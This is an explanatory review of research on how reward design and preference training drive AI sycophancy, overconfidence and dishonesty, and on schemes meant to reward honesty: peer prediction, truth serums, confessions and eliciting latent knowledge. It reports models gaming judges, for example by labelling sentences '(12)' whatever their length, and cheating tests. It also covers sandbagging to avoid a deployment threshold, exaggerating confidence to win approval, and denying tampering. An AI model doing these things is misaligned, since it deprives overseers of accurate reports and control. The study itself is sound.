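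Under strong pressure, the average difference in reward can wrongly predict whether agreement will rise or fall. Shapira and colleagues give a counterexample, which can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while 999 in a thousand corrections have a reward of 0 and the other has a reward of 6. The tilt is then 0.994 in favour of agreement. If the model starts out agreeing half the time, agreement rises to 66% at β = 1 but falls to 4% at β = 2, because the weight of the rare high-reward correction has grown to more than 160,000. A rare, very persuasive agreeing answer could have the opposite effect. Developers can therefore use the tilt to predict which way a little training will shift agreement, but not the result of a lot of training.

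Developers can also optimize for reward without training, by sampling N answers and returning the one with the highest reward. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar covariance formula for this method, in which the weight depends on an answer's reward rank instead of the reward itself. In the muscle example, the method returns the correction only if all N samples are corrections, so agreement is 75% with two samples and 97% with five. These rates would be the same whether 51% or 99% of raters favoured agreement, since only the order of the two rewards matters.

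### Tracing the tilt to the raters

The reward model learns its tilt from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one, so Shapira and colleagues define a bias statistic on these pairs. For each pair, they convert the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer to log-odds. They then average the log-odds over the pairs the starting model would produce. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' choices, this average equals the reward tilt exactly.

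Agreement can have the lower average reward even when most raters prefer it, because the statistic averages log-odds, which give a lopsided defeat far more weight than a narrow win. Suppose nine in ten of the agreeing answers are mild and beat the correction 60% of the time, for log-odds of 0.405. The other one in ten endorse something so silly that they win only 1% of the time, for log-odds of −4.6. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, yet the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.6 ≈ −0.09, so weak optimization pressure would make the model slightly less sycophantic.

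Shapira and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible with any majority short of unanimity. With large majorities, this mostly doesn't matter in practice. If agreement won 75% of comparisons in an example built the same way, a reversal would require the silly answers to win no more than about once in 50,000 comparisons. Developers should worry mainly about misreading narrow majorities.

Circular preferences, which the formula can't fit, cause a different problem. In another counterexample, raters mostly prefer the agreeing answer b to the correction d, d to the correction c, and c to b. The bias statistic is positive, at 0.316, but the fitted reward's tilt is negative, at −0.066. For milder misfits, Shapira and colleagues prove that a bias of 0.405 ensures a positive tilt if all win rates, real and fitted, lie between 10% and 90% and the reward model's predictions for mixed pairs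 are off by less than 3.6 percentage points on average.

The bias is towards agreeing with the user, whatever the user's view. Raters may favour an answer that agrees with a user who blames a recession on one party, and also favour one that agrees with a user who blames the other. Including both sides of an issue in the data therefore doesn't cancel the bias.

### A penalty on agreement

If developers know how much the reward favors agreement with false beliefs, they can correct for it. Suppose they subtract λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the muscle example, training then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^β × exp(−βλ). When λ = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405, this factor is 1 at any pressure β, so the model still agrees half the time, as it did before training.

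With many answers of each kind, the penalty is

λ = (1/β) × ln(average weight of agreeing answers / average weight of correcting answers)

or zero if that is negative. It can depend on the pressure. In the example with the one brilliant correction, it is 0.66 at β = 1 and zero at β = 2. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies no more sycophantic than the starting model, this penalty gives the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced. It leaves the relative odds among the agreeing answers unchanged, and likewise among the corrections, so the model keeps whatever else it learned from the raters.

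The guarantee is modest, since a model that began by endorsing half of its users' mistakes may continue to do so. The penalty also depends on a detector of agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest another language model, a small trained classifier or a probe of the policy's internal activity, and they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy. But answers often agree through framing or omission, and training will still favor any forms of agreement that the detector misses.

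Suppose the model agrees bluntly 25% of the time, agrees with hedging another 25%, and otherwise corrects the user. Raters like both kinds of agreement equally, but the detector only catches the blunt kind. At β = 5, with a penalty of 0.405 for detected agreement, blunt agreement falls to 9% and hedged agreement rises to 72%. The detector would show sycophancy falling by more than half, even though total agreement had risen from 50% to 81%.

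Someone also has to know when the user's belief is false, because the penalty applies only then. If developers applied it to every prompt, they would discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right.

### A taste for confidence

Raters may also prefer answers that sound sure. With the correctness bonus in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a model still gets the highest reward by stating its actual confidence. A bonus for sounding confident changes this because it rises with the confidence stated, so the model can get a higher reward by overstating its confidence.

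Suppose the reward is the quadratic payment plus c for each unit of stated confidence q. If the model's real belief is p, its expected reward, apart from a constant, is

−(q − p)² + cq

The slope of this with respect to q is −2(q − p) + c, which is zero at q = p + c/2. With c = 0.2, a model whose confidence is 70% does best to report 80%.

| Stated confidence (real belief 0.7) | Quadratic payment | Confidence bonus | Total |
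|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.93 |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.93 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

A small exaggeration lowers the score only slightly under a proper scoring rule, because the loss grows with the square of the error. The bonus grows in direct proportion to the error, so some exaggeration raises the total reward for any positive c, however small.

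A bonus of 0.2 reflects a weak preference. In a reward model, it would mean that 55% of raters prefer an answer stated with complete confidence to the same answer stated with none. Adding it to a Brier score of equal weight would raise every reported probability by ten percentage points, up to the ceiling of 100%. Without the Brier score, the best report would be 100% whatever the model believed.

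Economists studied this problem in human experts before it arose in chatbots. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) considers an expert who earns a proper score but also cares about the decision that the forecast leads to, and develops scoring rules that make honesty optimal again. Developers who knew c could likewise subtract cq from the reward.

They could also correct the reports afterwards. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) point out in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* that under the Brier score a linear bonus shifts every report by the same amount, so one published correction works for every reader. With c = 0.2, readers would subtract 0.1. This fails only for beliefs of 0.9 or higher, which are all reported as 1. Under the log score the shift depends on the belief, and the same bonus moves 0.70 to about 0.74 but 0.95 only to 0.96. Someone who knows the bonus can still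 calculate the belief from the report.

### The credibility trilemma

In practice, stated confidence often has to pass a threshold to earn a reward, such as permission to act. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) consider an AI agent that chooses an action, states its confidence that the action will succeed, and needs an overseer's approval. Its reward combines a proper score with the value of acting when approved. They prove that no such agent can be as helpful as possible, perfectly calibrated and always approved at once.

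The theorem assumes that the overseer's approval depends on the agent's stated confidence, and that on some tasks the most helpful action has a chance of success below the approval threshold. The agent knows this chance exactly, but the overseer doesn't. In the proof, an agent that is both helpful and calibrated faces one of these tasks. It picks the most helpful action and reports the real chance of success, which is below the threshold, so the overseer will usually refuse.

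The result is less alarming than its name. An overseer sets a threshold to refuse some actions, and the theorem shows that an honest agent will have some refused. It doesn't show that honesty and helpfulness conflict, and the paper describes arrangements that achieve both by giving up some autonomy.

The result also depends on a strict definition of "calibrated", under which the agent must report its real chance of success on each task. If 75% of an agent's actions succeed and the approval threshold is 70%, the agent can claim 75% every time. It will always get approval, and by the usual frequency measure it is perfectly calibrated. Lovén and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that the overseer learns nothing about the individual task from such reports.

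Suppose an agent wins approval by reporting at least 70% confidence, and approval is worth 0.09 on the scale of the Brier score. An agent that is 50% sure loses 0.04 on its Brier score by claiming 70% but gains 0.09 from approval, so it exaggerates. One that is 30% sure would lose 0.16, so it reports honestly. In general, an agent below the threshold exaggerates if approval is worth more than the squared distance from its belief to the threshold. Here, that is every agent whose belief is between 40% and 70%.

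These reports all come out as exactly 70%, and no later correction can separate them. But Lovén and Tarkoma show that the overseer may not need to tell them apart. An overseer who wants to approve exactly the actions with at least a 40% chance of success can do so by setting the threshold at 70%. The exaggerated reports still mislead anyone else who believes them. And if approval were worth more than 0.36, some agents below 40% would claim complete certainty to get it, so no threshold would exclude them.

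Lovén and colleagues say that none of this applies to ordinary preference training, because RLHF and direct preference optimisation contain no proper score. The overconfidence these methods produce therefore comes from optimising an imperfect measure, and better data could reduce it. The trilemma begins when developers add a Brier score to a preference reward. To first order, the best report then exceeds the belief by half the product of the preference reward's relative weight and its slope in confidence. With equal weights and a constant slope of c, this is the c/2 derived above. The paper's appendix proves that any bonus that isn't constant destroys strict propriety. In the abstract, this result is stated only for non-affine incentives, meaning ones that aren't a straight line, but the linear bonus destroys strict propriety too.

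The experimental evidence is of little use for judging the effects of training, because the experiment selected among a model's answers without training it. Lovén and colleagues sampled up to 32 answers from Qwen 2.5 7B on each of 100 checkable tasks and kept the one with the best total of Brier score and approval bonus. With a large bonus, the Brier error of the kept answers was 41% higher than with no bonus. On hard tasks, about 66% of the kept confidences fell just above a 70% threshold, compared with 19% without selection. This shift reflects the selection formula, which rewarded confidences above the threshold. The confidences were also averages of the probabilities the model gave to its own words. Its stated confidences were useless, since 93% of the selected answers in an earlier run were given with complete certainty.

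By one paper's bound, about 600 checked answers are enough to detect a ten-point exaggeration of confidence in a deployed system, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of a miss. The paper favors removing the incentive to exaggerate by having a separate model, rewarded only for accuracy, report the confidence. *Rewarding Doubt* does something similar within one model by rewarding only the stated confidence.

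### Where raters favour correction

The theorems are symmetric, so preference training can lower agreement as well as raise it, depending on what raters prefer. If 40% of raters prefer the agreeing answer instead of 60%, the reward gap is −0.405, and the same pressure that raised agreement to 88% lowers it to 12%. If raters disliked overconfidence, c would be negative, and a model that was 70% sure would score highest by stating a confidence below 70%.

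When Shapira and colleagues picked the highest-scoring of several sampled responses, sycophancy rose on prompts where agreement had the higher average reward and fell on prompts where correction did. Public reward models gave agreement the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts tested, so correction had the higher average on most of them.

In this theory, preference training amplifies whatever raters favour, so whether it rewards the truth on a given question depends on the raters. Lovén and colleagues argue that further rounds of RLHF won't fix sycophancy as long as the incentive behind it remains. That is true if raters favour confident, agreeable answers, but their paper takes this premise from earlier studies and doesn't test it.

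### Who favours agreement?

A rater may favour an answer that agrees with the user because it seems more supportive, without sharing the user's belief. Or the rater may hold the same false belief and think the answer is correct. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if the second reason matters much, people who rate answers to their own prompts will produce more tilt towards agreement than independent raters.

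A made-up case shows how large the difference could be. Suppose 30% of people believe that muscle turns into fat, and 90% of them prefer the agreeing answer, compared with 10% of everyone else. Independent raters then choose agreement 34% of the time, for a tilt of −0.66. If the users who expressed the belief do the rating, they choose it 90% of the time, for a tilt of 2.2. Training on the same two answers would therefore discourage agreement in the first case and encourage it in the second.

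Nobody has tested the conjecture directly, but one episode is consistent with it. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings ChatGPT users gave to answers to their own prompts. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the ratings may not be the only cause of the sycophancy.

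The best evidence on raters' preferences supports this case less strongly than the theory's examples do. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how much the answers in three preference datasets agreed with the user. They then subtracted the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed less from the share in which it agreed more.

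| Dataset | Who rated the answers | All claims | False or indefensible moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of an open platform | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The overall preference for agreement is small, and much of it comes from cases where the user was right. On valid factual claims, for instance, the margin in favour of agreement was over 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. But on moral claims that called for pushback, Chatbot Arena voters strongly favoured agreement, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured resistance.

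The conjecture would predict that contrast, since Chatbot Arena collects votes from users in their own conversations. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and instructions to raters, so the comparison isn't a clean test. And over all claims, the crowdworkers favoured agreement slightly more than the real users did. Settling the matter would require giving the same pairs of answers both to the people who wrote the prompts and to independent raters.

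Shapira and colleagues suggest that written rules or oversight by other models could avoid the raters' biases, but a model judge can also be biased. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. They trained Llama 3.2 3B for 1,000 steps against grading rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed these values. The models trained on rubrics that emphasised them agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often. When the values were picked at random, emphasising them sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

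## The case that honesty can be rewarded without an answer key

When nobody can check an answer, developers can score each report by how it relates to other reports on the same question, instead of by whether raters like it. Or they can leave the answer's reward as it is and add a separate reward for an honest account of where the answer fell short.

### Reports that predict other reports

Suppose two raters read the same 100 pieces of medical advice, and each privately judges every piece sound or unsound. They agree that 68 are sound and 8 are unsound. They disagree about the other 24, and each rater judges 12 of those unsound. Each rater therefore judges 20 pieces unsound in total, and the other agrees on 8 of them, so a rater who finds a piece unsound can expect the other to agree only 40% of the time.

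Paying the raters for agreement would make doubters lie, because calling the advice sound would match the other rater 60% of the time. Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser described in 2005, instead pays a rater for helping to predict the other's report. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) apply the idea to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, with the score

log P(other's report, given yours) − log P(other's report)

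A rater says "unsound" 20% of the time overall, but 40% of the time when the other rater says it. Two raters who both say "unsound" therefore earn ln(0.4/0.2) = 0.69 each. Two who both say "sound" earn only 0.06 each, because that verdict was already likely.

| Your report | Other says sound | Other says unsound | Average if you find it sound | Average if you find it unsound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
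| Sound | 0.06 | −0.29 | 0.01 | −0.08 |
| Unsound | −0.29 | 0.69 | −0.14 | 0.10 |

Honest reporting earns the higher average reward in both cases, but only if the other rater is honest too. If the other rater calls everything sound, a rater who has doubts loses 0.29 by being honest and gains 0.06 by lying. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium here but not a dominant strategy.

In Qiu and colleagues' version, the probabilities come from a separate language model, the "expert". The expert's predictions can be scored with the logarithmic rule, which rewards it for stating them honestly too. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if all the models share the same prior beliefs about how answers go together, and that no other equilibrium gives any model a higher score. In the example, honest raters score about 0.03 on average. If both raters call everything sound and the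 expert is certain that they will, they score zero, because no report can improve a prediction that is already certain.

Real models learn from different data and won't share a prior. For that case, Qiu and colleagues prove a weaker result, that honesty is approximately an equilibrium if there are enough participants and experts from the same population. Suppose models' probabilities never differ by more than a factor of 1.65, one answer never shifts the probability of another by more than that factor, and a participant may gain at most 0.1 by lying. For yes-or-no questions, being 90% sure of the result then requires over 500 participants and as many experts. Smaller groups may work, but the theorem doesn't cover the experiments, which used far fewer models.

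### Preference pairs without raters

Qiu and colleagues tested whether such scores could repair a model that had learned to deceive. They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. To build the repair data, they had four copies of the original model answer questions in subjects from mathematics to law, and told one copy to deceive. The expert was SmolLM, which has 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as Llama.

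The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question formed a preference pair, and the damaged model trained on 120,000 such pairs with direct preference optimisation. The pairs had the same form as ordinary preference data, but a peer-prediction score, not a rater, determined which answer was preferred. The training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on pairs chosen by a language-model judge, even one with 7 billion parameters.

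This experiment is good evidence that preference training can reward truth without an answer key, but the conditions were favourable because three of the four copies that supplied the answers were honest. The same training had little effect on a Llama model that hadn't learned to deceive, so the experiment shows that the training can undo learned deception, but not that it can make the original model more honest.

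With some experts, honest copies outscore deceptive ones only when most copies are honest. When Qiu and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter Mistral as the expert, deceptive copies scored lower than honest ones when a quarter of the copies were deceptive, but higher when half or more were. With a 360-million-parameter expert, a copy that switched from honesty to deception scored lower on average even when most of the others were deceptive.

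Qiu and colleagues suggest why a weaker expert can work better. A strong expert can mostly work out the answer alone, so a participant's answer adds little to its predictions. A weak expert has to rely on the participant, so a misleading answer damages its predictions more. The next table gives the correlation between scores and correctness for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Language-model judge |
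|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the 7-billion-parameter expert, correct answers tended to score lower than wrong ones. Size isn't a reliable guide either. In another test, a 3-billion-parameter expert scored the honest copy of a larger model above its deceptive twin on only 44% of questions, while a 7-billion-parameter expert did so on 81% for a much smaller model. Qiu and colleagues sensibly recommend trying several experts on questions with known answers and keeping the best one, but this means the method still needs a small answer key.

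It also works best in fields that already have larger answer keys. Across topics within a field, the correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

The psychologist Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) doesn't need an expert. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how common each answer will be. An answer then scores

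ln(actual share of respondents / predicted share)

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions.

Suppose 100 raters judge one piece of medical advice, and 30 find it unsound. If the raters' beliefs match the earlier example, those 30 predict that 40% of the others will find it unsound, and the remaining 70 predict 15%. The geometric mean of these predictions is about 20%, so "unsound" scores ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.40. "Sound" scores only −0.09, even though 70% of raters chose it, because the geometric mean of the predictions for it was 77%.

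The method works because a respondent's own opinion is evidence about what others think. Someone who finds the advice unsound should expect that view to be more common than other people predict, and therefore expect to score highest by stating it. A second score gives respondents a reason to predict honestly too, by penalising predictions more the further they are from the actual share of each answer.

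*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* applies this to a single model. After a user gives an opinion on a true-or-false question, the model samples 64 answers to it, which serve as the respondents. The paper assumes that these answers behave like respondents who share a prior, draw their private opinions independently from the model's real belief, and maximise their scores. It also assumes that each answer is evidence about the others, and that each has a fixed probability of repeating the user's view instead of stating the private opinion.

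Under these assumptions, the paper proves that in a large enough group, repeating the user's view scores lower on average than answering honestly, even if some of the group is sycophantic. It also proves that the group can't raise the score for its answers by agreeing on some other rule for answering.

This ranking of rewards doesn't settle where training converges, according to the paper. It assumes that the predictions already match how the group behaves, and early in training they may not. If half the answers side with the user and the group predicted only 40%, siding with the user scores ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.22. Sycophancy should therefore rise at first, by the paper's account, and it did in four of the five training runs that used parts of the truth-serum score. A model could also get stuck siding with the user. If all 64 answers repeat the user's view and the group predicted 100%, every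 answer scores zero, and training has nothing to reinforce.

### What the truth serum did in training

Before training, a user's opinion changed the answer of SmolLM3 3B, a small open model, on 23% of test questions. After training with a label-free reward, it did so on 4%, and accuracy when the opinion was present rose from 80% to 93%. Rewarding correct answers directly did about as well, bringing the rate to 5%. Fine-tuning on labelled examples with made-up user opinions did slightly better, at 1%, and used about an eightieth of the computation.

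The result didn't carry over well to other models. The next table shows the percentage-point change in how often the user's opinion altered the answer.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that also asks for a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | −19.0 | −18.5 |
| Phi-3 mini | −9.2 | −12.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +0.7 | −9.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | +2.0 | −3.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +3.0 | −1.0 |

The changes for Llama, Qwen and Gemma aren't statistically significant. The researchers also used the correct answers to choose the version of Phi-3 they tested, because the version their usual rule picked gave the same answer with or without the user's opinion. In a separate test where users pushed back over five turns, all five models held out longer, three of them significantly.

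The theorem may not explain the success with SmolLM3. In one run, the researchers rewarded only the predictions. Since that reward doesn't depend on the answer, it shouldn't discourage sycophancy, yet sycophancy fell by 14 points, possibly because the prompt told the model it would be rewarded for answers that were more common than expected. When the researchers instead rewarded only the answers, the model collapsed onto a single answer, and its accuracy fell to about 50%.

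Stronger guarantees did not produce better results either. Robust Bayesian truth serum, a variant for which honesty is an equilibrium in groups as small as three, increased sycophancy by 11 points under the ordinary prompt. Peer Truth Serum, which has the weakest guarantee of the mechanisms the researchers tried, reduced it by 15 points. The researchers conjecture that rewarding rarer answers more is what matters, but they also note that the robust variant's scores are noisier, which could explain its failure. The experiments can't distinguish these explanations because they used only 100 test questions and one run per method.

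### Is honesty ever dominant?

In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) have one model generate answers and several others, the discriminators, label each answer correct or incorrect. They claim a stronger guarantee, that honest labelling is each discriminator's best strategy whatever the others do.

The reward depends on how two discriminators judge the same two batches of answers. For each batch, a is the number of answers both called "correct", d is the number both called "incorrect", and b and c are the numbers of disagreements in each direction. The batch's score is ad − bc, the determinant of the table of counts, and the reward is the product of the two batches' scores.

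Suppose each batch has four answers, two correct and two incorrect, and both discriminators label them all honestly. Each batch scores 2 × 2 − 0 = 4, and the payment is 16. If one discriminator instead labels everything "correct" while the other stays honest, they agree that two answers are correct and disagree on the other two. Each batch then scores 2 × 0 − 2 × 0 = 0, and the payment is zero. Paying nothing for blanket approval is an advantage over paying for agreement, which rewards it.

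Chen and colleagues' proof doesn't require honest peers, but the dominance it establishes is weaker than their wording suggests. If the other discriminator approves everything, the payment is zero whatever the first one does, so all strategies, including honesty, are equally good. By the inequality they rely on, honesty is strictly better than uninformative labelling only if the other discriminator's labels carry some information about the answers, though those labels can be noisy or even consistently false.

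Consistently false labels also get the same reward as true ones. If one discriminator swaps "correct" and "incorrect" throughout, each batch's score is 0 − 2 × 2 = −4, and the reward is still (−4) × (−4) = 16. The truth serum's scores also stay the same if all 64 answers state the opposite of what the model believes and the predictions are swapped too. A reward that depends only on how reports relate to each other can't distinguish true labels from consistently reversed ones.

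In practice, the starting point decides whether a model settles on honest reporting or on the inverted code, in which "true" means false. Language models already use "true" and "correct" in their ordinary senses, and a model that gradually moved to the inverted code would pass through a mixture of the two that carried less information and received less reward. Chen and colleagues' proof that labelling converges on honesty also assumes that the discriminators start close to honest and stay there.

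Their experiments used three models of about 7 billion parameters as discriminators. After ten rounds of updates, majority votes were right on 87.0% of questions in ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, compared with 78.0% for the best alternative tested. On MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, the figures were 70.7% and 60.0%. The gain is smaller against the best single discriminator, which scored 82.9% on ARC-Challenge and 62.7% on MMLU on its own. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, the scheme scored 22.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

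### When the models share an error

The guarantee for peer elicitation games also assumes that discriminators' judgements are independent once the truth is fixed. Chen and colleagues consider this assumption natural because the models run separately. But models that learned from much of the same text can make the same mistakes even when they run separately.

When discriminators share an error, dishonest reporting can receive a higher payment than honest reporting. Suppose every other discriminator calls long answers correct and short ones incorrect, although length is unrelated to correctness. Each batch contains four answers: one long and correct, one long and incorrect, one short and correct, and one short and incorrect. If a discriminator knows the truth and reports it, each combination of its label and theirs occurs once per batch, so the payment is zero. If it labels by length instead,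 each batch scores 4 and the payment is 16. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes each discriminator has no information beyond a single private judgement, which it can report or distort.

In the truth-serum experiments, one model produces all 64 answers, so they share its errors. The paper says the reward would preserve a wrong belief. It also cites a 2026 warning by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues that polling models doesn't consistently improve accuracy and can amplify their shared misconceptions. Rewarding surprise is better than rewarding agreement when some answers reflect better information, but it can't help if none do.

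Suppose all the models in the weather example rely on the jammed wind gauge and report "no wind", except one that detects the fault and honestly reports "windy". If the expert predicts that 95% of the others will report "no wind", and lowers that to 80% after seeing the "windy" report, the better-informed model scores ln(0.80/0.95) = −0.17 whenever another model reports "no wind".

Qiu and colleagues offer a partial reply, which is that a well-informed answer can help an expert predict less informed ones, just as someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. For example, an answer explaining that the gauge had jammed might lead the expert to predict that other models would be misled. The expert must be able to follow the explanation, which would be hard for the very small models that worked best in their tests.

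### Fitting a proper score to preferences

A reward can also reflect preferences and still favor honesty if the preferences are used to choose among proper scoring rules, since all of these rules reward honest reporting. Adding a bonus for confidence would instead reward exaggeration.

*Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* applies a proper scoring rule to written reviews, building on a method by Wu and Hartline. In two university algorithms courses, students reviewed each other's homework, and the instructor also reviewed each submission. A language model turns the instructor's reviews of an assignment into a list of points, such as whether the base case of a proof is correct. For each point, it records whether a student's review agrees with it, disagrees with it or doesn't mention it. The scoring rule then compares these records with the instructor's.

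Suppose the base case is correct in 80% of submissions. The following scores are proper for that point.

| Student's review | Base case is correct | Base case is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Says it is correct | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Doesn't mention it | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Says it is wrong | 0.4 | 0.9 |

A student who hasn't checked the base case averages 0.5 in every row, so bluffing gains nothing. A student who has checked it does best by reporting what they found. Many other sets of numbers have this property, with larger or smaller gaps between the scores. The paper searches for the set whose total best matches the marks the instructor gave the reviews. The gaps are larger for points that matter to the instructor, while for unimportant points the score hardly depends on what the student says.

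The fitted scores correlated with the instructor's marks at 0.72, compared with 0.29 for Wu and Hartline's unfitted rule. The guarantee of honesty holds if the language model reverses a review's meaning no more than half the time. The guarantee also assumes that a student either knows whether a point is true or knows only how often it is true in general.

This method still needs an instructor's review of each submission, which serves as a written answer key. It uses preferences to decide how much each point counts and the review to decide what is true. Wu and Hartline suggest that such scores could help language models avoid the manipulation that RLHF encourages, but they didn't test the idea. Ordinary preference data contains no such review.

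### A separate reward for confessing

*Rewarding Doubt* separates the reward for stated confidence from the answer itself. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) extends this separation to a written report. After answering, the model is prompted to write a "confession" that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, whether it followed each one, and any doubts or judgement calls.

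A judge model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a programming test can therefore keep the reward for passing and earn another for admitting how it passed. The judge assesses whether the account is accurate from the confession and the evidence in it, without an answer key.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that honesty is the "path of least resistance" in a confession, even when the model can fool the judge about its answer. In the paper's example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so it earns the most reward by cheating. In the confession, however, honesty earns more reward whenever the judge is more likely to accept an honest admission than a false denial. A judge that accepts half of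 false denials therefore still rewards honesty more, as long as it accepts more than half of honest admissions.

Barak and colleagues expect this condition to hold in most cases. A model that has cheated can show exactly how, and a judge can check one specific fault more easily than search a whole answer for faults. The argument isn't a theorem like the ones for scoring rules. The reward still depends on a judge's opinion, and whether h is greater than f is an empirical question whose answer can vary with the kind of fault.

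OpenAI tested the argument with a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write text with a set number of words in each sentence, such as a chef's letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence whatever its real length, and the judge missed more and more violations during training. Although the same judge scored the confessions, the share of violations that the model admitted rose to nearly 100%.

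The inequality predicts this result. The judge couldn't count the words reliably, but it could recognise an honest admission once the model had pointed to a particular sentence. A second run that trained the model on the same task without rewarding confessions would make the experiment stronger, since a model might learn to recognise and admit its own trick without any extra reward.

### More honest or more thorough?

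OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour such as cheating and hallucination. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI's wording suggests that this is a share of all cases, including those where the model followed its instructions. If so, the model failed to confess a larger share of its violations. For example, if it misbehaved in a fifth of cases, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations.

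Almost all the failures came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't detected its mistake. This fits the theory, since a model can't report a mistake it hasn't detected. It also means confessions are least useful for honest errors, which may be the most common kind.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say that its misbehaviour had caused it to fail an instruction, and less likely to say it wasn't sure. Its confessions changed little when it hadn't misbehaved.

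Results on sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability, appeared to get worse. In the test, the model is told that its developers won't deploy it if it scores above 50%. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say it did so to stay below the threshold. Barak and colleagues treat these cases as borderline, but a confession without the motive omits the most important fact, because the motive distinguishes sandbagging from ordinary mistakes.

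These results may not show an increase in honesty. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well before the training, and OpenAI's researchers found no deliberate omissions before or after it. If the model wasn't lying in its confessions, the improvement may only mean that its reports became more thorough. A clear test would start with a model that lies when asked about its behaviour and see whether confession training makes it stop.

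The improvement probably reflects more than learning to please the judge used in training, because the tests used different tasks and a different judge, which checked for one specific kind of misbehaviour in each task. Longer confessions could still have raised the scores a little by mentioning more possible faults. A model that tries harder to find out whether it broke a rule is arguably more honest in the sense that matters to users. But this effort wouldn't necessarily help when a model already knows it broke a rule and has a reason to hide it.

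It is also unclear whether a separate channel makes confessions honest. Researchers at Anthropic tried several ways of teaching a model to reserve part of its output for honest statements. None worked better than training the model to be more honest in general and then asking it to use that part of the output. Their models had learned to lie or had been given a reason to, which made this a harder test than OpenAI's.

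The condition that h exceed f is also hardest to meet for the faults that matter most. Suppose a model has tampered with a measurement so subtly that the judge accepts a denial 99% of the time, but accepts an honest explanation only 95% of the time because it is complicated. The model then gets more reward by denying the tampering or by confessing only to some small fault.

Developers could respond by giving the judge more computing time or by penalising proven omissions more heavily. With a penalty of c for a denial that the judge rejects, the expected reward is 0.99 − 0.01c for denying and 0.95 for confessing, so honesty is rewarded more when c is above 4. If the judge caught only one denial in a thousand, the penalty would have to exceed 49, and if it caught none, no penalty would be enough.

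## The case that feedback on behaviour cannot guarantee honesty

False denials that a judge can't catch are one case of a problem that arises with every question whose answer the evaluator can't check. In 2021 Paul Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) named it eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training a model to report the information it has about things its evaluator can't observe.

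### The diamond and the photograph

*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) retells ARC's example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Human judges watch simulated burglaries through a camera and reward the AI if the diamond is still there at the end. If a thief tapes a photo of the diamond over the lens, the judges see a diamond and give the reward, even if the AI has worked out from its other sensors that the diamond is gone.

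Suppose developers now train a second output of the same AI to answer questions about the vault, and reward answers that match the judges' verdicts. This output might learn to put the AI's own conclusions into English, which ARC calls being a direct translator. Or it might learn to report what a person watching the camera would conclude, which ARC calls being a human simulator. Friedl and colleagues call the second an evaluation simulator, since the evaluator may be another program.

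Better cameras help only if the evaluator lacks information. Sometimes the evaluator has the information but can't interpret it. For example, a drone might send its operator raw laser measurements that only the drone can use to compute the shapes of nearby objects.

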